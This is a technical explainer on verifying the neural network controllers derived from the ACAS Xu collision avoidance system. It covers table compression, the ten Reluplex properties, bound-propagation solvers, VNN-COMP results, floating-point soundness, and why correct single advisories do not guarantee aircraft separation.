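# System-level verification of neural network controllers: proof and simulation in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance case

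## The collision avoidance system and the neural networks made from it

System-level verification of a neural network controller means trying to show that a machine steered by a neural network stays out of dangerous states for as long as it runs. It covers the network, the vehicle that carries out its commands, and anything else moving nearby. Much of the research uses one example, a set of neural networks made from an early version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. This example is suitable because the networks are small and the event to prevent is easy to specify.

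The ownship is the aircraft that carries the collision avoidance system, and the intruder is the aircraft it must avoid. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when the two are simultaneously less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically. Once a second, the system issues an advisory, which is either a manoeuvre, such as "strong left", or "clear of conflict", which means that no manoeuvre is needed.

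### From written rules to a table of scores

Large passenger and cargo aircraft already carry an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses a long list of hand-written rules to instruct pilots. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe two weaknesses. First, the rules rely on pilots responding in a fixed way, but real pilots' responses vary. Over Überlingen in 2002, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb. The other crew descended as TCAS instructed, and the system did not reverse that instruction in time. Second, TCAS alerts too readily. In some situations, more than 80% of its alerts come during normal procedures that carry no collision risk.

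The US Federal Aviation Administration set up the ACAS X programme to replace it. In ACAS X an optimisation program computes the logic and stores it as a table of numbers, so that an update means loading a new table and leaving the code alone. ACAS Xa, for large crewed aircraft, tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for large unmanned aircraft, can also order turns, and the neural network work concerns the turns. (There are further variants for small unmanned aircraft and for helicopters, listed in MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, an overview from a Massachusetts computing centre.)

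The optimisation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. This is a model with a set of states $s$ (where the aircraft are and how they are moving), a set of actions $a$ (the advisories), a probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ one step after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. The reward carries a large penalty for an NMAC and a small one for each alert, with further penalties for reversing a turn or changing its strength. What the designers want is the choice of actions that collects the most reward over time. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the calculation in its standard form. Every pair of state and action gets a score $Q(s,a)$, initially zero, and the program repeatedly applies the Bellman update:

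$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the average score of the states it may lead to, assuming the system chooses the best available advisory from then on. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for slightly less, so that the scores converge. The best advisory in any state is then the one with the highest score.

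The vertical case can be pictured as a grid in which the rows are altitude differences and each column is one second nearer to a possible collision. In the last column, one cell is a collision and has a very high penalty. For each cell in the column before it, the program calculates the average penalty for "climb", "descend" and "no alert", given how pilots tend to respond, and keeps the action with the lowest average penalty. Then it moves back another column. The results can surprise people with years of TCAS experience. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that when the intruder is at nearly the same altitude, the best action is sometimes to wait a few seconds and see which aircraft ends up higher, since an early alert might send the aircraft the wrong way.

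The scores are averages. The optimisation balances a small chance of an NMAC against the nuisance of more frequent alerts, so it will accept some risk if removing it would require too many extra alerts. The table is therefore a very good policy under its own probability model, but it does not rule out an NMAC, and neither would a neural network that copied it perfectly.

### Why the table had to shrink

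In the ACAS Xu table for turns, seven variables describe an encounter. The ranges below are those of the neural networks discussed further on.

| Variable | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| $\theta$ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | full circle |
| $\psi$ | heading of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | full circle |
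| $v_{\text{own}}$ | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| $v_{\text{int}}$ | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| $\tau$ | time until loss of vertical separation | 0 to 100 s |
| $a_{\text{prev}}$ | previous advisory | five possibilities |

The first five variables describe the encounter as seen from above. The sixth, $\tau$, is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. At $\tau = 0$, only horizontal distance can keep them apart. The previous advisory is included for consistency, so that the score of "weak left" can depend on whether the aircraft is already turning left. There are five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second).

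Dividing each variable into discrete values gives a grid of 120 million states, and five scores for each state makes 600 million numbers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the size of this table at over 2 GB, even after the original output of hundreds of gigabytes was downsampled by a factor of 180. They estimate that a version under 120 MB would fit the avionics computers already in service. Newer hardware could hold more, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive. The 2 GB table would still not fit in the latest GE Aerospace flight management computers, which have 512 MB of memory according to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

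Ordinary compression did not shrink the table enough. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried using the table's symmetries and merging parts that were nearly alike. The mildest setting changed the best advisory in only 0.34% of states but left 812.6 MB. The most aggressive reached 172.7 MB, still too large, and changed the best advisory in 11.61% of states. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen later tested decision trees, which could get below 100 MB but then differed from the table in more than 6% of states.

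### Training a network to imitate the table

The neural networks used here are long formulas with adjustable numbers. Each artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This last step, $\max(0,x)$, is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The 2016 network replaced the table's 600 million numbers with about 600,000 adjustable ones, which reduced the storage a thousandfold, to 2.4 MB. Its best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of states.

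Training such a network to minimise the squared difference between its scores and the table's gives accurate scores but poor advice, because in many states the best and second-best advisories have almost equal scores, and a tiny error can swap them. Training the network only to pick the best advisory would avoid this problem but lose the scores, which the system needs to average over uncertain sensor readings and to choose one advisory that accounts for several intruders.

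The researchers' solution was a lopsided loss function. Julian and Kochenderfer's later version of it shows the idea well. Let $e$ be the network's score minus the table's score, and let $N$ be the number of advisories. Then the loss for one advisory in one state is

- $c(N-1)(e^2 + |e|)$ if it is the best advisory and the network has scored it too low,
- $c(e^2 + |e|)$ if it is some other advisory and the network has scored it too high,
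- $e^2$ in every other case,

with $c = 40$. Errors that could change the choice of advisory therefore cost far more than errors that could not. In the original experiments, plain squared error preserved the table's turning advisories 72 to 74% of the time, and an earlier lopsided loss preserved them 90 to 94% of the time.

The trick exaggerates the gap between the best advisory and the rest, which also makes the network respond less to "online costs". These are small adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to the table's scores during flight, and designers use them for tuning (for instance, to stop a strong turn from ending too early). In 2018, Julian and colleagues dealt with this by working out the best advisory after the online costs and training towards that. They also found a jump in the table's scores, caused by a penalty on "clear of conflict" that applies if the aircraft are on course to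 pass within 4,000 ft of each other. Smooth functions fit jumps badly, so they took the penalty out of the training data and added it back to the network's output. Their final controller is a set of networks plus some ordinary code.

In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the first network did slightly better than the table it came from, perhaps because its output varies smoothly between grid points, while the table uses the value at the nearest one. But the best advisory differs in 2.07% of the 120 million grid states, or roughly 2.5 million, and the percentage doesn't show where these states lie or whether several occur in a row. Between grid points, the table has no stored values to compare with the network's output.

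### The 45 prototype networks

The single large network was also about 50 times slower than a table lookup. With up to 30 intruders and several possible states to score for each, the system may need hundreds of evaluations in the one second between advisories. Two of the seven variables, the previous advisory and $\tau$, take only a few values in the table, so the researchers trained a separate small network for each combination of those values, with the five remaining variables as inputs. Only one small network has to run for a given state, which removes the speed penalty.

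The version that became a standard test case is the one that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used to demonstrate a new verification tool. It has 45 networks, one for each of five previous advisories and nine values of $\tau$: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and five outputs, one score per advisory. That makes 300 ReLUs and, counting weights and constants, 13,305 adjustable numbers per network, or just under 600,000 for the set. (The 2018 compression paper describes layers of 45 neurons, so its networks are close relatives and not the same ones.)

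Two details of these networks are easy to get wrong. Their scores have the opposite sign from the table's, so the lowest score marks the best advisory. The published lists of $\tau$ values differ. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists 50 seconds where Katz and colleagues list 40. Bak and Tran's recorded flights switch between networks at points consistent with 50. The difference affects only encounters in which the vertical gap is still closing.

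These prototype networks come from an early version of the table and are not the ACAS Xu system that was later standardised.

### HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS

Some of the ACAS X systems were still in development and closed to the public when Julian and Kochenderfer wrote, so they built two simplified systems and released the code. HorizontalCAS, modeled on early ACAS Xu, issues turn advisories, and VerticalCAS, modeled on early ACAS Xa, issues climb and descend advisories. For each system, they solved a Markov decision process, which took a few minutes of computing, and trained networks on the resulting table.

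| | Prototype networks | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Number of networks | 45 | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs to each network | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden layers | 6 of 50 neurons | 5 of 25 neurons | 5 of 25 neurons |
| States in the table | 120 million | 21.8 million | 36.4 million |
| Storage, table | over 2 GB | 40.6 MB | 1.22 GB |
| Storage, networks | under 3 MB | 442 KB | 103 KB |
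| Same best advisory as the table | about 98% (earlier single network) | 97.9% | 94.9% |

HorizontalCAS needs only three inputs because both speeds are fixed, the ownship's at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s. It has one network for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of $\tau$. VerticalCAS has one network per previous advisory. Its state consists of the altitude difference, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous advisory, and $\tau$, which here is the time until loss of horizontal separation.

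The VerticalCAS networks compress the table by a ratio of about 300 to one when both cover the same intruder speeds. The raw storage figures give nearly 12,000 to one, but the 1.22 GB table covers 39 different vertical speeds of the intruder, while the networks cover only an intruder in level flight. Agreement of 94.9% means that the advisory differs in about one state out of twenty.

Both systems are much easier to analyse than the full ACAS Xa and Xu specifications, which have state spaces up to four orders of magnitude larger, according to Christensen and colleagues.

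### Once round the control loop

In flight, the system receives noisy sensor measurements each second. A filter turns them into a handful of weighted possible states, and the system picks the advisory with the best weighted average score. Analyses of the neural network version often skip this step and assume the exact state is known. The previous advisory and $\tau$ then determine which network to run, the network turns the other five variables into five scores, and the best score determines the advisory. The aircraft turns for one second, both aircraft move, and the cycle repeats from the new state.

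The equations assumed to describe the movement are the plant model. For an ownship with speed $v$ and a constant turn rate $u$ in radians per second, one second of flight covers

$$\text{forward: } v\,\frac{\sin u}{u} \qquad\qquad \text{sideways: } v\,\frac{1-\cos u}{u}$$

A single advisory does little, and whether the aircraft miss each other depends on dozens of steps like the following one, from a flight that Bak and Tran computed with the prototype networks. The aircraft are at the same altitude, so $\tau = 0$. The ownship flies at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. They are 59,661 ft apart, the intruder is 63.37 degrees to the left of the ownship's nose, and the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". The network for this $\tau$ and previous advisory gives "weak right". One second later the distance is 58,493 ft and the intruder's direction is 64.88 degrees. Nearly all of that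 change in direction comes from the ownship's rotation, because by the formula above the turn has moved it sideways by less than 2 ft. The previous advisory is now "weak right", so a different network will produce the next one.

### What a verification result can claim

An open-loop property is a statement about the output of one network evaluation for a given set of inputs, and doesn't cover what the aircraft does next. For example, Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict" never gets the best score when the intruder is directly ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 ft away, and both aircraft are flying fast towards each other. A closed-loop property is a statement about what happens over time when the network repeatedly controls the aircraft, for example that no encounter beginning with the intruder more than 60,760 ft away ends in an NMAC.

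Proving a closed-loop property requires accounting for the reachable set, which is every state the system can reach from its starting states. Computing this set exactly is usually too hard, so many methods compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. Julian and Kochenderfer, for example, divide the space of encounters into small cells. If the network gives "strong left" in one part of a cell and "strong right" in another, they assume it could give either advisory anywhere in that cell. If the over-approximation contains no NMAC, the real system has none. Any NMAC it does contain may be a spurious counterexample, meaning one that the real system cannot reach.

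A method is sound if it never calls an unsafe system safe. The cell method is sound in this sense. Calling a system safe because a million simulated encounters went well is unsound, since the next one might go badly. Katz and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires every reported violation to be correct. A method is complete if it always settles the question. Checking every entry of a table against a rule is complete because the table is finite. The cell method is not complete. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed slightly looser turn rates in HorizontalCAS, an NMAC appeared in the computed set, and the method could not determine whether real aircraft could get there.

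A sound proof holds only for the plant model it is based on. If the ownship in the model starts every turn as soon as the advisory arrives, the proof does not cover an aircraft that starts turning three seconds later.

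## Checking a single network: inputs, outputs and solvers

For an open-loop property of a network $f$, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, use the formula

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

A property states that for every input $x$ that meets condition $P$, the network's output meets condition $Q$. $P$ is usually a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each component of $x$, and $Q$ usually compares output scores. A solver looks for an input that meets $P$ but whose output violates $Q$. If it finds one, the property is false and that input is a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the property holds.

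### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties for the prototype networks. (Cordeiro and colleagues count nine, and credit them to the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software.)

| Property | Situation | Required output | Networks tested in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intruder far away and much slower than the ownship | score of "clear of conflict" at most 1500 | all 45 |
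| 2 | same as property 1 | "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | the 36 with a turn as previous advisory |
| 3 | intruder straight ahead, flying towards the ownship | "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | 42 |
| 4 | intruder straight ahead, flying away but more slowly than the ownship | "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | 42 |
| 5 | intruder close, approaching from the left | "strong right" | 1 |
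| 6 | intruder at least 12,000 ft away and not ahead | "clear of conflict" | 1 |
| 7 | 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation, intruder anywhere | no strong turn | 1 |
| 8 | 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left", intruder behind | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 |
| 9 | intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right" | "strong left" | 1 |
| 10 | intruder at least 36,000 ft away, previous advisory "strong left" | "clear of conflict" | 1 |

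In full, the input box of property 1 is $\rho \ge 55{,}947.691$ ft, $v_{\text{own}} \ge 1145$ ft/s and $v_{\text{int}} \le 60$ ft/s, with the two angles free. Property 3 has a much smaller box, with angles in radians:

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

The intruder is within about 3.4 degrees of the ownship's nose and flying almost directly towards the ownship. Katz and colleagues excluded three networks from this check, those used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and loss of vertical separation is at least 60 seconds away.

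The aircraft in property 3 approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet in less than a second. If they are at the same height, no turn can prevent an NMAC in that time. Property 5 covers aircraft that are 250 to 400 ft apart, already inside the 500 ft limit. Proving these properties shows that the network's output is sensible in those states, but not whether its earlier advisories would have kept the aircraft out of them.

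### Why ReLUs make the problem hard

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. Once a solver fixes which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and linear programming can quickly determine whether any input in the box breaks the property. But each neuron doubles the number of cases, so 300 neurons give $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

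Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that checking a proposed counterexample is easy but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take a clause such as "A or B or C", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. The formula

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

gives 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is, and it needs only one ReLU. Build one of these for each of the $n$ clauses and add up their outputs. The sum reaches $n$ only if some choice of true and false satisfies every clause at once. A fast method for all ReLU networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly too. This is a statement about the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier.

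### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues built their solver, Reluplex, on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex starts with a guess that violates some of the constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables, so the output can temporarily differ from the value the neuron would compute from its input. It fixes these mismatches in the same way.

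A network with one input and two hidden neurons, adapted from their paper, shows the procedure:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

Suppose the question is whether any $x$ between 0 and 1 gives a $y$ between 0.5 and 1.

1. All variables start at 0. That is too low for $y$, so the solver raises $y$ to 0.5.
2. Since $y$ is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, the solver raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
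3. That neuron's input is still 0, and ReLU(0) is not 0.5. The solver raises the input to 0.5, which makes $x = 0.5$.
4. The second neuron's input is now $-0.5$ and its output is 0, as it should be. Every constraint holds, and the answer is $x = 0.5$.

The solver never had to split the problem into one case with a neuron on and another with it off. In larger networks it does so only after repairing the same neuron five times. Meanwhile it keeps tightening the upper and lower limits on every variable, and a neuron whose input can't change sign needs no split. The researchers often found that after the solver had split on about 10% of the neurons, these limits had settled all the others.

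Reluplex was first compared with five existing solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks. Each question had a solution. With a limit of four hours per question, the best of the other solvers answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for each, but it took far longer to check the ten properties.

| Property | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|
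| 1 | proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | proved for all 42 | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | proved for all 42 | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | timed out | |
| 8 | refuted | 11 hours |
| 9 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | proved | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex settled 166 of 171 combinations of property and network in about ten days of computing. Proving property 1 across 41 networks took around 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of $2^{300}$.

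The researchers judged the violations of property 2 acceptable, so the fault lay in the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory and may therefore keep advising a turn when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

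They also tested local robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the best advisory unchanged. They tried changes of up to 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1 in every input variable around five arbitrarily chosen inputs to one network. At three inputs, no change of up to 0.1 altered the advisory. At the other two, no change of up to 0.025 altered it, but some change of up to 0.05 did.

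### Bounds and splits

Most of today's leading tools calculate bounds on the network's output that hold everywhere in the box, then compare these bounds with the property. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lowest and a highest possible value from layer to layer.

Take the same two-neuron network, and suppose the property to prove is that $y \le 1.5$ whenever $-1 \le x \le 1$. The first neuron's input, $x$, lies between $-1$ and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's input, $-x$, has the same range, so its output also lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two gives

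$$0 \le y \le 2$$

which is too loose to prove the property. The property is nevertheless true, since $y$ is simply the absolute value of $x$ and never exceeds 1. The interval calculation lost the connection between the neurons: they cannot both output 1, because $x$ would have to be 1 and $-1$ at once.

Now split the box at zero.

- If $0 \le x \le 1$, the second neuron is off, so $y = x \le 1$.
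- If $-1 \le x \le 0$, the first neuron is off, so $y = -x \le 1$.

Both halves satisfy $y \le 1.5$, and together they cover the whole box, so one split has proved the property.

Linear bound propagation keeps some of the connection that intervals lose. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For a neuron whose input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$,

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

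In the example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ for the first neuron and $(-x+1)/2$ for the second. Adding them cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$, which proves the property without any split.

The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line can be chosen freely, and the choice affects how tight the bound is. Consider $y = x + 1 - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ on the same box, where the true maximum is 1. The lower line gives $y \le 1 + (1 - 2\alpha)x$, so the upper bound is 2 with $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, and exactly 1 with $\alpha = \tfrac12$. The α in α,β-CROWN, a leading verification tool, refers to a method that searches for good slopes automatically.

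For a full network, the tool reduces everything between input and output to a single linear bound. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the task as proving $F(x) > 0$ throughout a box. For property 1, $F$ could be 1500 minus the score of "clear of conflict" (with a check for $F \ge 0$, since the property allows a score of exactly 1500). The tool finds numbers $a_i$ and $b$ such that $F(x) \ge \sum_i a_i x_i + b$. If input $i$ ranges from $\ell_i$ to $u_i$, the smallest value of the right-hand side is

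$$\sum_i \big(\max(a_i,0)\,\ell_i + \min(a_i,0)\,u_i\big) + b$$

Each input takes its lowest value if its coefficient is positive and its highest value if its coefficient is negative. If the result is above zero, the property holds.

With several layers, the gaps between the lines and the real ReLUs add up, and the bound for a large box is often inconclusive. The solver then uses branch-and-bound, dividing the box and bounding each part. It discards the parts it has proved, divides the rest again, and continues until it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds because more neurons stay on, or stay off, throughout the box, and for those neurons the bound is exact. The prototype networks suit this approach because halving all five inputs produces only 32 smaller boxes. For networks with thousands of inputs, tools often split on neurons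 instead, as Reluplex does. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to how it uses such splits to tighten the linear bounds. Li and colleagues report that the tool can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

### The position in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared such tools every year since 2020. Its organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer scores 10 points, a timeout scores nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points. It also won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). A newcomer,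 Vibecheck, came second in 2026 with 2,278.6 points. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 1,813.6.

One of the competition's benchmarks consists of the ten ACAS Xu properties. It checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each.

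| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Solved, of 186 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 184 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 183 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 92 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool from RWTH Aachen University. It searches for a counterexample, calculates linear bounds once for the whole box, and stops if neither settles the question. It proved 54 of the 139 true instances. The leading tools, which can also split the problem into smaller parts, proved all 139.

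Ladner and colleagues number the instances without naming the properties, but the results fit a list ordered by property and then by network. Assuming that order, the only violations of properties 3 and 4 are in the six cases that Katz and colleagues left out. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per successful proof of property 1, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each took less than six seconds on every network. For property 6, Reluplex took 50 hours, Vibecheck about 8 seconds and PyRAT about 10. Reluplex timed out on property 7, which is false, and each of the top three tools found a counterexample in under two seconds. For some input in the property's range, the network's output is a strong turn even though the aircraft are 100 seconds from losing vertical separation.

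Some of the speed-up comes from newer hardware, since most of the tools in 2026 ran on machines with graphics processors. Even so, the original ACAS Xu benchmark is now too easy to show differences between the best tools. Another benchmark in the competition uses older networks, including ACAS Xu ones, rewritten so that they compute the same outputs but more of their neurons can switch between on and off. PyRAT solved only 94 of that benchmark's 120 instances, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved them all.

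### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The proofs described so far treat a network as a formula over real numbers. A computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds the rest away. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), on the verification of deployed networks, gives a small example. In double precision, rounding downwards,

$$2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53} = 0$$

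because $2^{53} + 1$ needs one more binary digit than the format can hold. If the computer subtracts first and adds the 1 afterwards, it gets 1. A neuron's weighted sum is a long series of additions, and different hardware or software may carry them out in a different order or with a different number of digits. The same network can then produce slightly different scores on different machines. If two advisories have nearly equal scores, that may be enough to change which one the system issues.

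Rounding can also affect the solver. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Their program checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded $10^{-6}$. They said that this did not guarantee soundness. On the 36 networks they tested for property 2, they reported 35 violations and one proof. If the order of instances described above is right, the 2026 tools found 34 violations and two proofs on the same networks, so at least one result differs. The cause may be a rounding error in 2017 or some small difference between the original networks and the competition's files.

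The file format is also a problem. Verification tools usually read a network in a standard format called ONNX, so they verify the converted copy. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. The documentation for convolution, a common operation, describes it in one sentence with no mathematical definition.

The competition's organisers faced the rounding problem when deciding which counterexamples to accept. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that met the specification to within a small tolerance. Under this rule, a property that was true as written could have a "counterexample" just outside its input box, so one tool could prove the property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct.

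In 2026 the organisers therefore required the input to lie exactly within the specified box. They ran the network on each input with a fixed version of the same software and checked the result:

- If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
- If the output breaks the property only to within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample cannot be used against a tool that claimed a proof.

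As Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, the reference software rounds too, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid on one machine and invalid on another. The new rule makes the competition's decisions repeatable, but it doesn't establish which answer is right.

Scoring also gives limited protection against false proofs, because a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples many inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports a property as true if the outputs it found stay within the limits. Its developer describes these results as unsound, but the tool reported 115 properties as true on the ACAS Xu benchmark and received no penalty.

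Some of the competition's benchmarks test soundness directly. One consists of 100 networks built from logic puzzles with known answers, much like those in the NP-completeness proof. SuperSimple got 14 of them wrong. Another contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. On that benchmark, the organisers penalised NeuralSAT eight times and α,β-CROWN once, which was α,β-CROWN's only penalty in the regular part of the competition. Vibecheck and PyRAT had no penalties in that part.

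A solver can account for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. To cover the deployed network as well, the bounds must also allow for every rounding error the network might make when it runs. PyRAT's developers claimed floating-point soundness without restriction in the 2025 report, when they entered the tool on a machine without a GPU. In 2026 they entered it on a machine with a GPU and limited the claim to calculations on the CPU. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the deployed network's rounding errors for robustness guarantees.

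Another approach is to have the solver write out its proof, so that a smaller, simpler program can check each step in exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues suggested this in 2017, and the competition's organisers now call it a longer-term goal to require such a proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds. Checking the proof would catch errors in the solver, but if the proof is about the real-number formula, it doesn't cover rounding in the aircraft's own computer. A safety margin would help with that rounding. If a solver proves that the score of "clear of conflict" is always worse than another advisory's by more than the largest possible rounding error, the deployed network will not choose "clear of conflict" either.

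## Why correct single advisories do not guarantee separation

Even if a solver had proved all ten properties of the prototype networks and accounted for every rounding error, the aircraft could still collide, because separation depends on every decision in the encounter, which network makes each one, and how the aircraft move between decisions. Bak and Tran make this point about property 3 before their closed-loop analysis.

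One second of flight consists of a decision and a movement:

$$a_t = \pi(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, w_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the encounter at second $t$, including $\tau$ and the previous advisory, $\pi$ is the whole set of networks, $F$ is the plant model, and $w_t$ is the intruder's action during that second. An open-loop property depends only on $\pi$. Safety also depends on $F$, because it requires that no sequence of these steps, from any starting state, leads to an NMAC. If the autopilot ignored the advisories, the aircraft would have no protection, but every open-loop property would still hold because the networks would be the same.

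### Two controllers that obey the same rule

A sensible rule can be too weak to guarantee separation even if the aircraft follows every advisory exactly. For example, suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, 12,000 ft apart and flying head-on at 600 ft/s each, so they would meet in 10 seconds. The intruder flies straight, and the rule is "if the intruder is ahead and closing, command a turn".

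One controller holds a strong left turn. At 3 degrees per second, the ownship flies along a circle of radius $600/0.05236 = 11{,}459$ ft. After 10 seconds it has turned through 30 degrees and moved sideways by

$$11{,}459\,(1-\cos 30^\circ) \approx 1{,}535 \text{ ft}$$

which is a comfortable miss.

Another controller alternates between strong left and strong right. In the first second, the heading swings from 0 to 3 degrees and the ownship moves $11{,}459\,(1-\cos 3^\circ) \approx 15.7$ ft to the left. In the next second, the heading swings back to 0 and the ownship moves another 15.7 ft to the left. After 10 seconds it has moved only 157 ft to the left, and an NMAC occurs. The controller commanded a turn every time, and the intruder was never more than 10 degrees off the nose.

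The sideways distance grows roughly as $15.7\,t^2$ in the steady turn and as $15.7\,t$ in the alternating one. After one second, both aircraft have received the same advisory and are in exactly the same place.

Requiring a specific turn direction doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the rule requires "strong left" whenever the intruder is closing and within 3.4 degrees of the nose, the width used in property 3. A controller can obey this rule and command "strong right" at all other times. Each left turn soon takes the intruder out of that sector, so the rule stops applying and the controller turns right. Its ten advisories are left, left, right, right, left, right, left, right, right, right, and they move the ownship about 126 ft.

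A check made only when an advisory is due can also miss an NMAC. If the alternating controller starts at 12,600 ft instead, the aircraft are about 620 ft apart at both 10 and 11 seconds, but they pass within about 160 ft of each other in between.

These controllers are contrived, but repeated reversals are a real concern. Julian and Kochenderfer could not rule them out for HorizontalCAS after allowing for sensor error, and found them in VerticalCAS when pilots responded late.

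### Where the gap comes from

The ten properties leave most of the input space unconstrained. Property 3, for example, covers about one forty-millionth of a network's input space by volume. Volume is a poor measure of importance because most encounters are harmless, but the properties are also limited in what they require. Six of the ten restrict unnecessary or excessive alerts. If a network always gave "clear of conflict" the best score, and that score was low enough, it would satisfy properties 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10 without ever advising a turn. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) also notes that the properties do not account for all possible scenarios.

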